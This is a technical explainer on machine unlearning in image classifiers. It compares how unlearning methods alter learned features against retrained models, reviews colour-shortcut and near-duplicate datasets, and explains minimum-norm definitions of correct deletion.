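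$$-\eta\,g_i\Big(\langle\phi_r(x_i),\phi_r(x_j)\rangle-\langle\phi_u(x_i),\phi_u(x_j)\rangle\Big).$$

The dot products for all pairs of images make up a model's Gram matrix, $K$. Proposition 3.1 of the paper squares these disagreements and adds them up over every $x_j$. It then adds up the totals for $N$ separate updates, one on each image, each starting from the same pair of heads:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\|F^{+}_{r,i}-F^{+}_{u,i}\|^2}{\eta^2\|g_i\|^2}=\|K_r-K_u\|^2.$$

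Here $F^{+}_{r,i}$ holds the retrained model's scores for all $N$ images after the update on $x_i$. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The equation is exact if no $g_i$ is zero.

Two images and a representation with a single number are enough to see it at work. Let the retrained model represent the images as 1 and −1, with a head of 1, and let the unlearned model represent them as 2 and −2, with a head of 0.5. Both models output 1 and −1. Their Gram matrices are

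$$K_r=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_u=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\end{pmatrix},$$

which differ by 3 in every entry, so the right-hand side is $4\times 9=36$. To check the left-hand side, take a step on the first image with $\eta g=0.1$. The retrained head drops to 0.9, and the outputs become 0.9 and −0.9. The unlearned head drops to 0.3, and the outputs become 0.6 and −0.6. Each output is off by 0.3, the squares add up to 0.18, and dividing by $0.1^2$ gives 18. The step on the second image gives another 18.

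These two representations differ only in scale, so a step a quarter as large would have kept the unlearned model's updates equal to the retrained model's. Changing the step size works only if one model's Gram matrix is a multiple of the other's. If the models differ in which images they represent as similar, no single step size can make all the updates match.

The division by $\|g_i\|^2$ matters in practice because the gradient's size varies between images. When both models already classify a retained image with confidence, the gradient and the real gap are close to zero. Both models misclassify a forgotten image once its true label is restored, so the gradient is large and the difference in representation should show. Relearning a deleted class is therefore the natural way to test for that difference.

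Dolgova and colleagues also consider a looser standard, under which a difference between the two representations is harmless if the unlearned model's current head gives it no weight. They prove that a harmless difference stays harmless after a training step on image $x$ only if it is orthogonal to $\phi_u(x)$. If the representations of the images used for further training span the whole space, only a zero difference stays harmless after a step on each image.

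### From Gram matrices to features

The distance between two Gram matrices is a single number, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the unlearned model has lost something or kept too much. Dolgova and colleagues split the matrix into features, using a definition from *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023).

They start by running a fixed set of images through a model and subtracting the average representation. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the images vary most, the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most after that, and so on. Each component $i$ has a response $u_i$, a list of $N$ numbers that records where each image falls along the direction, scaled to unit length. It also has a strength $\lambda_i$, which measures how widely the images spread along it. Together they rebuild the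 Gram matrix of the centred representation:

$$\widetilde K=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i u_i^\top .$$

Centring cannot increase the distance between two Gram matrices, so the centred distance is a lower bound on the disagreement in Proposition 3.1. The responses are useful because they can be correlated across two networks shown the same images, even though the networks' coordinates have no common meaning. Jiang and colleagues preferred components to single neurons because neurons overlap in what they encode and one feature may be spread over many of them. A component need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as colour or shape.

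Features also vary from one training run to the next. Jiang and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 45,000 of the 50,000 training images, and took 50 components from each network. They grouped similar components and got 680 clusters, so at least 360 of the 1,000 components were alone in their cluster. In a comparison between one unlearned model and one retrained model, much of this chance variation would look like a failure of unlearning.

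Dolgova and colleagues compare sets of 20 models. They pool the top $K$ components of all 20 retrained models and cluster them by the absolute correlation of their responses. Two components can share a cluster only if their correlation reaches a threshold $\gamma_{\text{corr}}$, set at the 90th percentile of the correlations between components of different models. Each cluster $t$ counts as one feature, with an average response $c_t$ and an average strength $w_t$.

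Next they look for each retrained feature in the set $\mathcal M$ of unlearned models. Its match quality $\rho_t$ is the highest absolute correlation between $c_t$ and any top component of any model in $\mathcal M$. They turn this into a penalty,

$$d_t=\sqrt{1-\min\{1,\rho_t/\gamma\}^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is normally twice $\gamma_{\text{corr}}$ and never above 1. A correlation of $\gamma$ or more costs nothing, one at 80% of $\gamma$ costs 0.6, and one at 60% costs 0.8. With the clustering threshold itself as $\gamma$, so many mediocre matches counted as perfect that the scores of different methods bunched together. Dolgova and colleagues chose the factor of two by checking that two independent groups of retrained models still came out close to each other.

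The feature discrepancy weights these penalties by strength:

$$D_{\text{feat}}(\text{retrained},\mathcal M)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2 d_t^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t^2}}.$$

Suppose the retrained models have two features, with strengths 4 and 3. If the unlearned models match the stronger feature but entirely lack the weaker one, the discrepancy is $3/5=0.6$. It would be 0.8 if they lacked only the stronger feature.

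This formula covers features that retraining produces and the unlearned models lack. Swapping the two sets, $D_{\text{feat}}(\mathcal M,\text{retrained})$, measures extraneous features, which the unlearned models have and retraining does not produce. A two-sided score combines them:

$$D_{\leftrightarrow}=\sqrt{D_{\text{feat}}(\text{retrained},\mathcal M)^2+\frac{\sum_s v_s^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}\,D_{\text{feat}}(\mathcal M,\text{retrained})^2},$$

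where the $v_s$ are the strengths of the unlearned models' own features. CKA, the similarity score described earlier, is symmetric and cannot separate missing from extraneous features.

The measure is lenient because it counts a feature as recovered if even one of the 20 unlearned models has a good match, however rarely the method produces one. Differences in strength also don't affect the measure when the responses match. In the two-image example, both models have the response $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with strengths 2 and 8, so the feature discrepancy is zero although a single step separates their outputs. Dolgova and colleagues checked strengths separately for the original model's ten strongest features. Several unlearning methods matched a feature's response but not its strength, and the error could be considerably larger on forgotten images than on ordinary test images.

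### Eight methods on CIFAR-100

The main experiment removes 20% of the training data by dropping one class from each of CIFAR-100's 20 superclasses, which are groups of five related classes such as fish or flowers. The network is the ViT-Tiny whose standard accuracies appeared earlier. For each model, 75 components cover at least 80% of the total feature strength. Dolgova and colleagues built the sets of 20 models three times and averaged the results.

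"Retrained" has a weaker meaning here than elsewhere. Both the original and the retrained models were fine-tuned for 50 epochs from the same ViT-Tiny, which was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a large general image collection. The pre-training data may well have included pictures of the deleted classes, so the retrained models show the effect of leaving those classes out of fine-tuning and could still contain some knowledge of them from pre-training.

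Five of the eight methods are fine-tuning, random labels, NegGrad+, SalUn and influence unlearning. Dolgova and Stich's method, Local Teacher Distillation (LTD), labels forgotten images with the predictions of a small network trained on similar retained images.

AMUN (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) searches for a small change to each forgotten image that makes the model misclassify it, doubling the permitted change until it finds one. It then fine-tunes the model on the real images and on the altered ones with their wrong labels. An altered image and its original are almost identical but have different labels, so the model becomes less confident about the original, as a retrained model would be about an image it had not trained on. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that after AMUN removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10, strong membership inference attacks did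 no better than guessing.

The eighth method, from *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), inserts a small trainable map $f$ between the representation and the head, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. One part of the loss, $\|f(z)-z\|^2$, keeps the representations of retained images close to their original values. The other part pulls each forgotten image's representation toward those of randomly drawn training images, and is smallest when it equals the average representation of the whole dataset.

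Representation Unlearning is the best of the eight methods by the usual scores. Its retain and test accuracies are within 0.2 points of the retrained model's, and its forget accuracy is 2.8%. But it has the largest feature discrepancy on images of the deleted classes. This may be because the method aims to move all twenty deleted classes toward one point, whereas a retrained model would presumably place an image from a deleted class near the retained classes it resembles.

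The other methods failed to match the retrained models' features in different ways. Influence unlearning left the original model's features almost unchanged. Others changed the features a lot without bringing them close to those of the retrained models, and no method came close on the forgotten images. Most of NegGrad+'s mismatch was missing features, which suggests that it suppressed more than it should have. Retraining removed and added roughly equal amounts of features relative to the original model, so a method that only erases features would not match a retrained model even if it erased the right ones.

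### Transfer to flowers

A model that lacks a feature should do worse on a task that needs it. Dolgova and colleagues froze each representation and trained a new linear head on Flowers-102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. They then measured which of the retrained model's features were missing on the flower images.

| | Missing retrained features | Accuracy on Flowers-102 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.000 | 90.29 |
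| Original model | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| Representation Unlearning | 0.079 | 85.61 |
| LTD | 0.099 | 85.49 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| AMUN | 0.151 | 78.00 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Retraining without the 20 classes did not reduce accuracy on flowers, while random labelling lowered it by nearly 15 points. Accuracy drops steadily down the table except at NegGrad+, which scores 4 points higher than SalUn although it lacks slightly more of the retrained model's features. Across the eight unlearning methods, discrepancy and accuracy have a strong correlation of about −0.89, but eight methods is a small sample, and the NegGrad+ result shows that discrepancy does not determine accuracy. The relationship was similar on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

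Good transfer is not evidence of forgetting. The original model, before any unlearning, comes within 0.6 points of the retrained model. Influence unlearning, which failed to unlearn the deleted classes, does equally well. The flower test detects damage to features that retraining would have kept, so a method that leaves the model unchanged passes it.

A method's result also depends on which images are compared. Representation Unlearning has the second-lowest discrepancy of the eight methods on flowers and the highest on the forgotten classes. Its map was trained to move the features of images from the forgotten classes, and little in that training would change the features of flower images. A single feature discrepancy therefore means very little without the set of images it was measured on.

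### Relearning half of the forget set

Forget accuracy cannot distinguish the unlearning methods when a new head is trained only on the retain set. Dolgova and colleagues therefore trained each new head on the retain set plus half of the forgotten images, then measured accuracy on the whole forget set. They compared the difference in this accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models with the two-sided feature discrepancy on forgotten images.

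For most methods, the more an unlearned model's features differed from the retrained model's, the more the two models differed in how easily they could relearn the deleted classes. Some methods produced features that made relearning easier than the retrained model's did, and others made it harder. The original model and influence unlearning formed a separate group. Their features were still close to those trained on the deleted classes, which would make the classes easy to relearn.

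Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, found related differences using another network, other methods and another measure. They deleted one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18 and trained ten retrained models to see how much retraining varies. They held out an eleventh as a control to see what results the tests give for a correct deletion. Among the methods they tested, SSD shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. POUR, tested in the versions POUR-P and POUR-D, edits the representation on the basis of neural collapse. Amnesiac unlearning tries to reverse the training updates that came from the forgotten data.

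The table gives the average CKA with the ten retrained models, measured on forgotten images. The last two columns compare the representation's average movement away from the original model with the movement that retraining causes. A cosine of 1 means the two movements have the same direction, and a negative cosine means their directions are partly opposite.

| | Forget accuracy (%) | CKA, forgotten images | Cosine of movement, forgotten | Cosine of movement, retained |
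|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out retrained model | 0.00 | 0.800 | 0.956 | 0.543 |
| Original model | 98.65 | 0.580 | – | – |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 0.517 | 0.925 | −0.280 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.603 | 0.884 | −0.336 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 0.087 | 0.767 | 0.278 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 0.627 | 0.816 | 0.401 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 0.630 | 0.849 | 0.064 |

Pairs of retrained models scored between 0.777 and 0.836 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of feature similarity, for forgotten images. All seven unlearning methods in the study scored below that range, so chance variation between training runs does not explain the difference. SCRUB and Amnesiac produced models that were less similar to the retrained models than the original model was. SCRUB moved the features of forgotten images in nearly the right direction on average, but moved those of retained images partly the wrong way.

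Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned models on five forgotten images and counted the epochs until accuracy on the deleted class's test images reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs and POUR-D 15 or 16, in two runs out of three, and both kept over 76% accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB needed only 4 or 5, but by then it misclassified every test image of the retained classes, which suggests that it had started to label every image as the deleted class. Amnesiac never reached 90% within the allotted time. The fast relearning after SSD and POUR-D fits the idea that some information about the class remained, although the estimates are rough with only three runs per method.

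*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) also found that unlearning did not necessarily bring a model's representations closer to the retrained model's, yet it draws the opposite lesson, that successful unlearning does not require this. That is right if success means matching the retrained model's outputs at the moment of deletion, but Proposition 3.1 shows that the match may not last past the next update to the head.

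### Restoring the missing features

The correlations with transfer and relearning could have another explanation. An unlearning method that heavily disrupts the network might lose both the retrained model's features and accuracy, without one loss causing the other. To test this, Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly and trained new heads on the changed features.

The researchers paired each unlearned model with the retrained model that had the same random seed. To remove an extraneous feature, they subtracted its contribution from the representation, giving $\Phi-r_i v_i^\top$, where $\Phi$ holds the representations of all the images, $v_i$ is the component's direction and $r_i$ is its unscaled response. To restore a missing feature, they took the retrained model's response to the same images and added it as an extra coordinate. When they did both at once, they put the restored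 response in a direction that the removal had emptied. They applied the changes in four stages, which corrected at least a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the measured mismatch.

With SalUn, restoring missing features recovered most of the accuracy lost on flowers and pets. In the relearning test, removing extraneous features and restoring missing ones brought the model substantially closer to the retrained model. LTD and NegGrad+ behaved the same way, and for NegGrad+, restoring features alone recovered much of the accuracy lost on the two transfer tasks. The relearning results also held on forgotten images that Dolgova and colleagues had not used to construct the feature changes.

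The control on flowers and pets added the same number of random responses instead of the retrained ones, and this did not produce the improvement. The relearning control kept the removals and randomised only the additions. This still helped SalUn, but less than the full correction did, so removal seems to account for part of the effect. In this test, AMUN started on the opposite side of the retrained model from SalUn. The full correction reduced AMUN's gap to the retrained model, while the random version increased it.

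These controls are weaker than they look, because a random response is only a projection of the unlearned model's own activations onto a random direction. A linear head could already compute it from those activations, whereas a restored response adds information from another trained network. The comparison shows that this information helps, but not that it has to come from the features selected using the discrepancy. Adding randomly chosen components of the retrained model, or components of the original model, would have been a harder test. The procedure also needs a retrained model for every unlearned one, so it is useful for studying the mismatch but not as an unlearning method.

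### Other networks and a natural colour cue

Dolgova and colleagues repeated the comparison with ResNet-56, a convolutional network, on the same 20-class deletion, and again found that methods with similar accuracies had very different features. They also varied the group size for ResNet-56, using 10, 20 and 30 models. Independent sets of retrained models were more similar to each other when the groups were larger. The overall pattern held, though the scores of individual methods shifted. In a test of removing one class from a ViT-Tiny trained from scratch on SVHN, most methods left the features close to the original model's, and the differences between methods were too small to rank them.

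Dolgova and colleagues also tested a deletion related to shortcuts. They took 20 CIFAR-100 classes of fish, aquatic mammals, trees and flowers, and measured the average colour of a five-pixel border around each picture. They deleted the marine pictures whose border had a blue value more than 10 above both red and green, and the plant pictures whose border had a green value more than 10 above both red and blue. This forget set made up 4.64% of the training images. Retraining on the rest should weaken the link between border colour and class. The same kinds of feature mismatch appeared as in the earlier deletions, and for SalUn, correcting the mismatch again moved later behaviour toward that of the retrained model.

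This colour cue occurs naturally in the photographs, and nobody controlled how well it predicted the labels before or after the deletion. The planted shortcut in the same paper is in its mathematical example, not in its network experiments. The feature discrepancy also doesn't identify which features changed, so a large value could come from losing a colour feature, a shape feature or one that has no name. To find out whether a classifier uses colour or shape, an experimenter needs images in which the two point to different classes.

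## How datasets with a colour shortcut are built

MNIST digits are grey, so an experimenter who colours them controls exactly how often the colour matches the digit. An experimenter who uses natural photographs, such as the marine and plant pictures of Dolgova and colleagues, has to work with whatever correlation the images contain. The main example here is the dataset Block and colleagues made to test whether an unlearning method can switch a model from using shape to using colour.

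### The recipe

1. **Choose the classes.** Block and colleagues use only the digits 0 and 1. This choice sets the difficulty of the core feature. 0 and 1 are among the easiest digits to tell apart, so shape competes with colour more strongly here than it would for 4 and 9.

2. **Assign the colours.** Every retained 0 is green and every retained 1 is red, so colour predicts the label perfectly in the retain set. The strength of the colours affects how readily a network picks them up.

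3. **Set the share of conflicting examples.** Block and colleagues take a random 10% of the digits and give them the opposite colour. This share affects what the original model learns. They write that colour is "no longer predictive" in the full dataset, which is too strong, since colour alone still gives the right label for about nine images in ten. But a model that fits all the training images needs something besides colour. At the 0.5% share of Kwon and colleagues, the original model relies heavily on the shortcut.

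4. **Decide which examples form the forget set.** Here it consists of all the conflicting images, so deleting them removes all the evidence against the colour rule. If the forget set were a random tenth of the whole dataset instead, about 10% of the retained images would still be conflicting, and retraining would have little reason to change rules.

5. **Make evaluation images in which colour and class disagree.** Block and colleagues copy training images and replace each label with the class that the colour indicates. A colour rule gets all of these labels right. A shape rule gets only the aligned images right, so its score depends on how many conflicting images the evaluation set contains.

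Block and colleagues train a small convolutional network on this data, using 250 epochs (passes over the data) for the original model and 100 for the retrained one.

### Why retained images cannot separate the two rules

Two digits and two colours give four kinds of image:

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Digit 0** | Retain set. Shape and colour both indicate 0. | Forget set. Shape indicates 0, colour indicates 1. |
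| **Digit 1** | Forget set. Shape indicates 1, colour indicates 0. | Retain set. Shape and colour both indicate 1. |

Let $s(x)$ be the class that an image's shape indicates and $c(x)$ the class that its colour indicates. Every retained image has

$$s(x)=c(x)=y,$$

where $y$ is its label. A model that follows shape and a model that follows colour therefore predict the same class for every retained image, and any score computed from those predictions is the same for both. Their losses may differ, but only because one model is more confident than the other. Testing on new images doesn't help if the new images have the same colouring.

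A linear probe trained on the retained images has the same problem. "Red" and "1" apply to the same images in that set, so a probe for colour and a probe for the digit would be the same classifier.

Two mixed rules also fit the retained images perfectly. A model could answer 1 only if the image is both red and a 1, or it could answer 1 if either is true. The "both" rule labels every conflicting image 0, and the "either" rule labels every conflicting image 1. An evaluation set therefore needs red 0s as well as 1s that aren't red, because on red 0s alone the "either" rule gives the same answers as a colour rule.

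### Other designs

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST, before coloured digits were used in unlearning research, to study classifiers that fail when a correlation in the training data changes. The dataset includes random label errors, which limit the accuracy of a shape rule, and random colour flips, which limit the accuracy of a colour rule. If 25% of the labels are wrong and colour disagrees with the label in 10% of the images, a shape rule gets 75% of the training labels right and a colour rule gets 90%. Training would then favour colour even if the two rules were equally easy to learn. In the retain set of Block and colleagues, both rules get every label right, so a preference for colour has to come from the network and the way it is trained.

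Block and colleagues also built a dataset in which colour is a label to be erased. They made grey, red and green copies of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained a network with two heads, one for the object and one for the colour. The retain set contains all the grey images. The forget set contains a random 5% of the red images and an equal number of green ones. Colour is unrelated to the object, so there is no shortcut. A model retrained on only the grey images should predict "grey" for any image.

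Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, put a red patch of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the image, in the top-left corner of half of CIFAR-10's training birds. The patched birds form the forget set, and all other images, including the unpatched birds, form the retain set. No other class has the patch, so the training data contain no conflicting examples. The original model can use the patch to identify birds, but it has to recognise the unpatched half without it. A model retrained on the retain set gets no training images with the patch, so it doesn't learn to connect the patch with birds. Correct deletion therefore removes this shortcut, whereas in the coloured digits it creates one.

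The patch experiment is of limited use for studying features, because Aylapuram and colleagues fine-tune only the last layer of an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-18 on the patched data. The patch could therefore affect the original model's head but not its representation. They also build masked copies of the birds, but use them to train one of the debiasing methods. An evaluator could measure reliance on the patch directly by putting it on cars or frogs and counting how many the model classifies as birds.

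The same paper uses two natural correlations. In CUB, the distance between camera and bird tends to vary with the species, and the forget set is the third of the pictures with the smallest bounding boxes around the bird. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the correlation is between gender and smiling, with about 60,000 pictures of smiling women and 10,000 of smiling men.

Kwon and colleagues use three datasets in which the shortcut is the scene. Waterbirds links the type of bird to the background, and BAR links actions to places. They built Biased NICO++ themselves from NICO++, a collection of photographs annotated with object and context. For each animal, they found the most common context, such as grass for cows, rock for lizards and water for cats, then oversampled the pictures with that context and undersampled the rest. In all three datasets, the training set has 99.5% aligned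 and 0.5% conflicting examples, and the test set is split evenly between the two.

The forget set in these experiments is one entire class, which is a problem on Waterbirds because it has only two. After the deletion, every retained image has the same label, so a retrained model can classify them all correctly by always predicting that label. Its perfect accuracy on the retained images is therefore no evidence that it recognises birds or backgrounds.

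| Design | Shortcut | Conflicting share of training data | Forget set | The shortcut in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured 0s and 1s (Block and colleagues) | Colour of the digit | About 10% | All conflicting images | Predicts every label |
| Grey, red and green copies (Block and colleagues) | None | Not applicable | Red and green images | Every image is grey |
| Patched birds (Aylapuram and colleagues) | Red patch | None | Patched birds | Absent |
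| BAR and Biased NICO++ (Kwon and colleagues) | Place or context | 0.5% | One class | Still predicts the other classes |
| Waterbirds (Kwon and colleagues) | Background | 0.5% | One of two classes | Only one label remains |

### Is colour really the easier feature?

Block and colleagues' main test depends on their claim that a model retrained on the retain set predicts from colour alone. They trained such models, but their results table doesn't include them. Testing a retrained model on red 0s and green 1s would check the claim directly. If it labels the red 0s "1" and the green 1s "0", its predictions follow colour. If it classifies some of them correctly, a perfect colour classifier would be the wrong target for unlearning.

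Kwon and colleagues observed that aligned examples were fitted first, but this is weaker evidence that colour is easier to learn than shape. Aligned examples outnumber conflicting ones by 199 to 1 in their data, so they dominate the early gradients however easy or hard they are. A fairer comparison would train one network to name grey digits and another to name the colours of randomly chosen digits, then count the training steps each needs.

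Which feature is easier to learn can also depend on how visible the shortcut is. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, blended a small MNIST digit into the top-left corner of CIFAR-10 pictures as a watermark. The watermark is random in the clean version and matches the picture's class in the skewed version, except that 1 in 16 or 1 in 128 of the skewed images keep their random watermark. A tenth of these random watermarks should match the class by chance, so about 5.6% or 0.7% of the skewed training images have a watermark that conflicts with their class. They made matched versions of Waterbirds in a similar way, with random or class-linked backgrounds.

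The table gives the error of a ResNet-18 on clean test images, as a percentage averaged over five runs.

| | Clean training data | Skewed, 1 in 16 random | Skewed, 1 in 128 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak watermark (blended at 1/4) | 4.1 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Strong watermark (blended at 3/4) | 4.3 | 11.5 | 25.3 |
| Waterbirds background | 2.1 | 8.5 | 18.2 |

Because the clean and skewed versions contain the same pictures, the extra error comes from the correlation between shortcut and class. In the 1-in-128 setting, a stronger watermark raises the extra error from about 7 percentage points to 21. Error also depends on the network. In the same setting with the strong watermark, it was 52.4% for VGG-11, an older convolutional network, and 11.6% for ConvNeXt-T, a newer one. Each dataset and network therefore needs testing to see whether colour is easy enough to learn that the network uses it in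 place of shape.

### How shortcuts are spread over the layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov designed their matched datasets to find out which layers are responsible for a shortcut. They tested three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, DeiT-Ti, and divided each into six blocks, with the head as the last. They then trained hybrids in which some blocks learn from clean data and others from skewed data. With $\mathrm{er}$ for the error on clean test images, they define two quantities for the first $i$ blocks:

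$$\text{encoding}_i=\mathrm{er}(\text{all skewed})-\mathrm{er}(\text{first } i \text{ clean, rest skewed}),$$

$$\text{forgetting}_i=\mathrm{er}(\text{first } i \text{ skewed, rest clean})-\mathrm{er}(\text{all clean}).$$

Encoding measures how much the early blocks lead the later ones to rely on the shortcut. Forgetting measures how much usable information about the core feature the early blocks have lost. Both grow from zero to the full extra error as $i$ goes from 0 to 6. The table shows the percentage of that total added by each successive block, for the strong watermark and for Waterbirds backgrounds, with 1 in 128 images random.

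| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, watermark, ResNet-18 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, watermark, DeiT-Ti | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Forgetting, watermark, ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, watermark, DeiT-Ti | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
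| Forgetting, Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |

The networks encode the shortcut across their middle layers rather than in any single block, earlier for a watermark than for a background, and they lose the core feature mostly in the final layers. A head trained on clean data removes about three quarters of the extra error (76.1% in the head column), even when all the layers below it learned from skewed data. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore still represent most of the core feature.

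A head trained on skewed data hardly relied on the shortcut when the layers below it had learned from clean data. For unlearning, this suggests that changing only the head might not be enough to turn a shape-based model into a colour-based one. However, Tsoy and Konstantinov did not test plain colour, and these networks started from ImageNet weights. An original model trained on the coloured digits may also keep more information about colour, since colour predicts the correct label for most of its training images.

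### Near-duplicates

Ordinary MNIST can be a poor test of forgetting because many of its digits look nearly alike. If a deleted 0 has many close lookalikes in the retain set, a model retrained without it will give almost the same output for it as the original model does. An unlearning method that changes nothing will then seem to match retraining.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, argue that gradient ascent often fails because the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent, and near-duplicates are an extreme case of such dependence. They also prove a result for any forget set $D_f$ chosen at random. The accuracy of the retrained model on the forget set, $\mathrm{Acc}_f$, must be close to its test accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_t$:

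$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_f|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2|D_f|\epsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 forgotten images, the chance of a gap of 5 points or more is below 1.4%. A good MNIST classifier gets about 99% of test images right, so correctly deleting random digits should leave accuracy on the forgotten images nearly as high.

Duplicates can also make the unlearning method give the wrong result. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues give an example with four identical points, two of which are to be deleted. Retraining on the other two keeps the same decision boundary. But a method that raises the loss on the deleted pair while lowering it on the retained pair produces gradients that cancel, as if all four points had been deleted. The method's best boundary then misclassifies the two retained points.

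Other work has found the same difficulty in practice. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) added near-copies of target images to MNIST, some made with random noise, and found that the targets still influenced the model after unlearning by relabelling. *LoTUS* (2025) used image hashing on MUFAC, a dataset of faces, and found that the forget and retain sets shared identical pictures under different file names.

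Opposite colouring partly answers the objection, because the forgotten digits are now the only red 0s and green 1s rather than a random sample of the training data. If the retrained model classifies by colour, it gets all of them wrong while the original model gets them right, so a method that leaves the original model unchanged fails this test.

The retain set still contains digits shaped much like the forgotten ones. It may even contain the same digits in their usual colour, since Block and colleagues do not specify whether they removed these. Their dataset can therefore be used to test whether a model has switched from shape to colour, but it is a poor test of whether the model has forgotten a particular person's handwriting.

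An automatic search for duplicates could miss this distinction. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to match each forgotten image with the closest retained image of the same class, using the cosine similarity of their representations in the original model. If those representations capture mainly shape, a red 0 and a green 0 will count as near-duplicates, even though their colours make them evidence for opposite rules. A search that compares pixels would be more likely to distinguish them.

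## Why deleting examples can make the shortcut the correct result

Block and colleagues consider unlearning correct once the model classifies digits by colour instead of shape. Both rules fit the retained images equally well, so the argument for colour depends on defining the correct result of deletion as the simplest of the equally accurate models. Whether real retraining would produce that model depends on how one measures simplicity and which model ordinary training finds.

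### A perfect fit is not enough

When a model has too few weights to fit all its data, a single setting of the weights typically gives the lowest training loss. Deleting examples changes that setting, so correct deletion can be defined as finding the weights with the lowest loss on the remaining examples (the retain set). This definition fails for a model large enough to fit every example, because the original weights already minimize the loss on the retain set.

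The original weights can still contain information about the deleted examples. Block and colleagues show this for linear regression with more weights than examples. Gradient descent that starts at zero only adds multiples of the training inputs, so the final weights are a combination of those inputs, including the deleted ones. Anyone who has the weights and the retained inputs can compute the part of the weights that no combination of retained inputs produces, and that part comes from the deleted data.

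Their definition avoids this by choosing the model with the lowest complexity $R$ among all those that fit the retain set. This choice does not depend on the original model. If only one model has the lowest complexity, the retain set alone determines the choice, so the chosen model cannot reveal anything about the forget set beyond what the retain set reveals. If several models tie, the definition does not choose between them.

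### Colour against digit with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show how this definition can select colour. Let $c$ be the colour and $d$ the digit, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The input is $(3c,\,d)$, the label is $d$, and the model's score is $3ac+bd$ for weights $(a,b)$. The factor of 3 makes colour the stronger signal.

An aligned example has $c=d$, and fitting it exactly requires $3a+b=1$. A conflicting example has $c=-d$ and requires $-3a+b=1$. The only solution to both equations is $(a,b)=(0,1)$, so a model that fits all the data ignores colour.

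Deleting the conflicting examples leaves only $3a+b=1$. Both $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac13,0)$ satisfy this equation; $(0,1)$ still works as before, while $(\tfrac13,0)$ ignores the digit. If $R$ is the length of the weight vector, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the solution with the smallest $R$ is $(0.3,\,0.1)$, with a length of about 0.32, compared with 1 for the original weights. The table gives both models' scores, and the sign of a score is the predicted label.

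| Input | Label | Original model, (0, 1) | Least-norm model, (0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), aligned | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−3, −1), aligned | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−3, 1), conflicting | +1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| (3, −1), conflicting | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The new model still gives the digit some weight, but its prediction matches the colour whenever the two conflict. It therefore misclassifies every conflicting example, which by this definition is the correct result of the deletion.

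Nobody needs to retrain to find these weights. Both retained inputs lie on the line through $(3,1)$. Projecting the original weights onto that line gives

$$\frac{(0,1)\cdot(3,1)}{(3,1)\cdot(3,1)}\,(3,1)=\frac{1}{10}(3,1)=(0.3,\,0.1).$$

The projection removes $(-0.3,\,0.9)$, which is at right angles to both retained inputs and so has no effect on their scores. The original model needed this part only for the conflicting examples.

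### Why loss gradients may not move the model

Theorem 2.1 of Block and colleagues covers any unlearning update of the form

$$\theta_u=\theta_o-P_r\nabla L_r(\theta_o)+P_f\nabla L_f(\theta_o)+\xi,$$

where $L_r$ and $L_f$ are the average losses on the retain and forget sets. The matrices $P_r$ and $P_f$ rescale the gradients without reversing them, and $\xi$ is random noise that averages to zero. Fine-tuning, gradient ascent, mixtures of the two and influence-function updates can all take this form.

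If the original model fits every example exactly and an exact fit minimises the loss, the gradients on the retain set and the forget set are both zero, so only the noise changes the weights. In the two-weight model with squared loss, the weights $(0,1)$ give zero error on every input, so neither descent on the retain set nor ascent on the forget set changes them.

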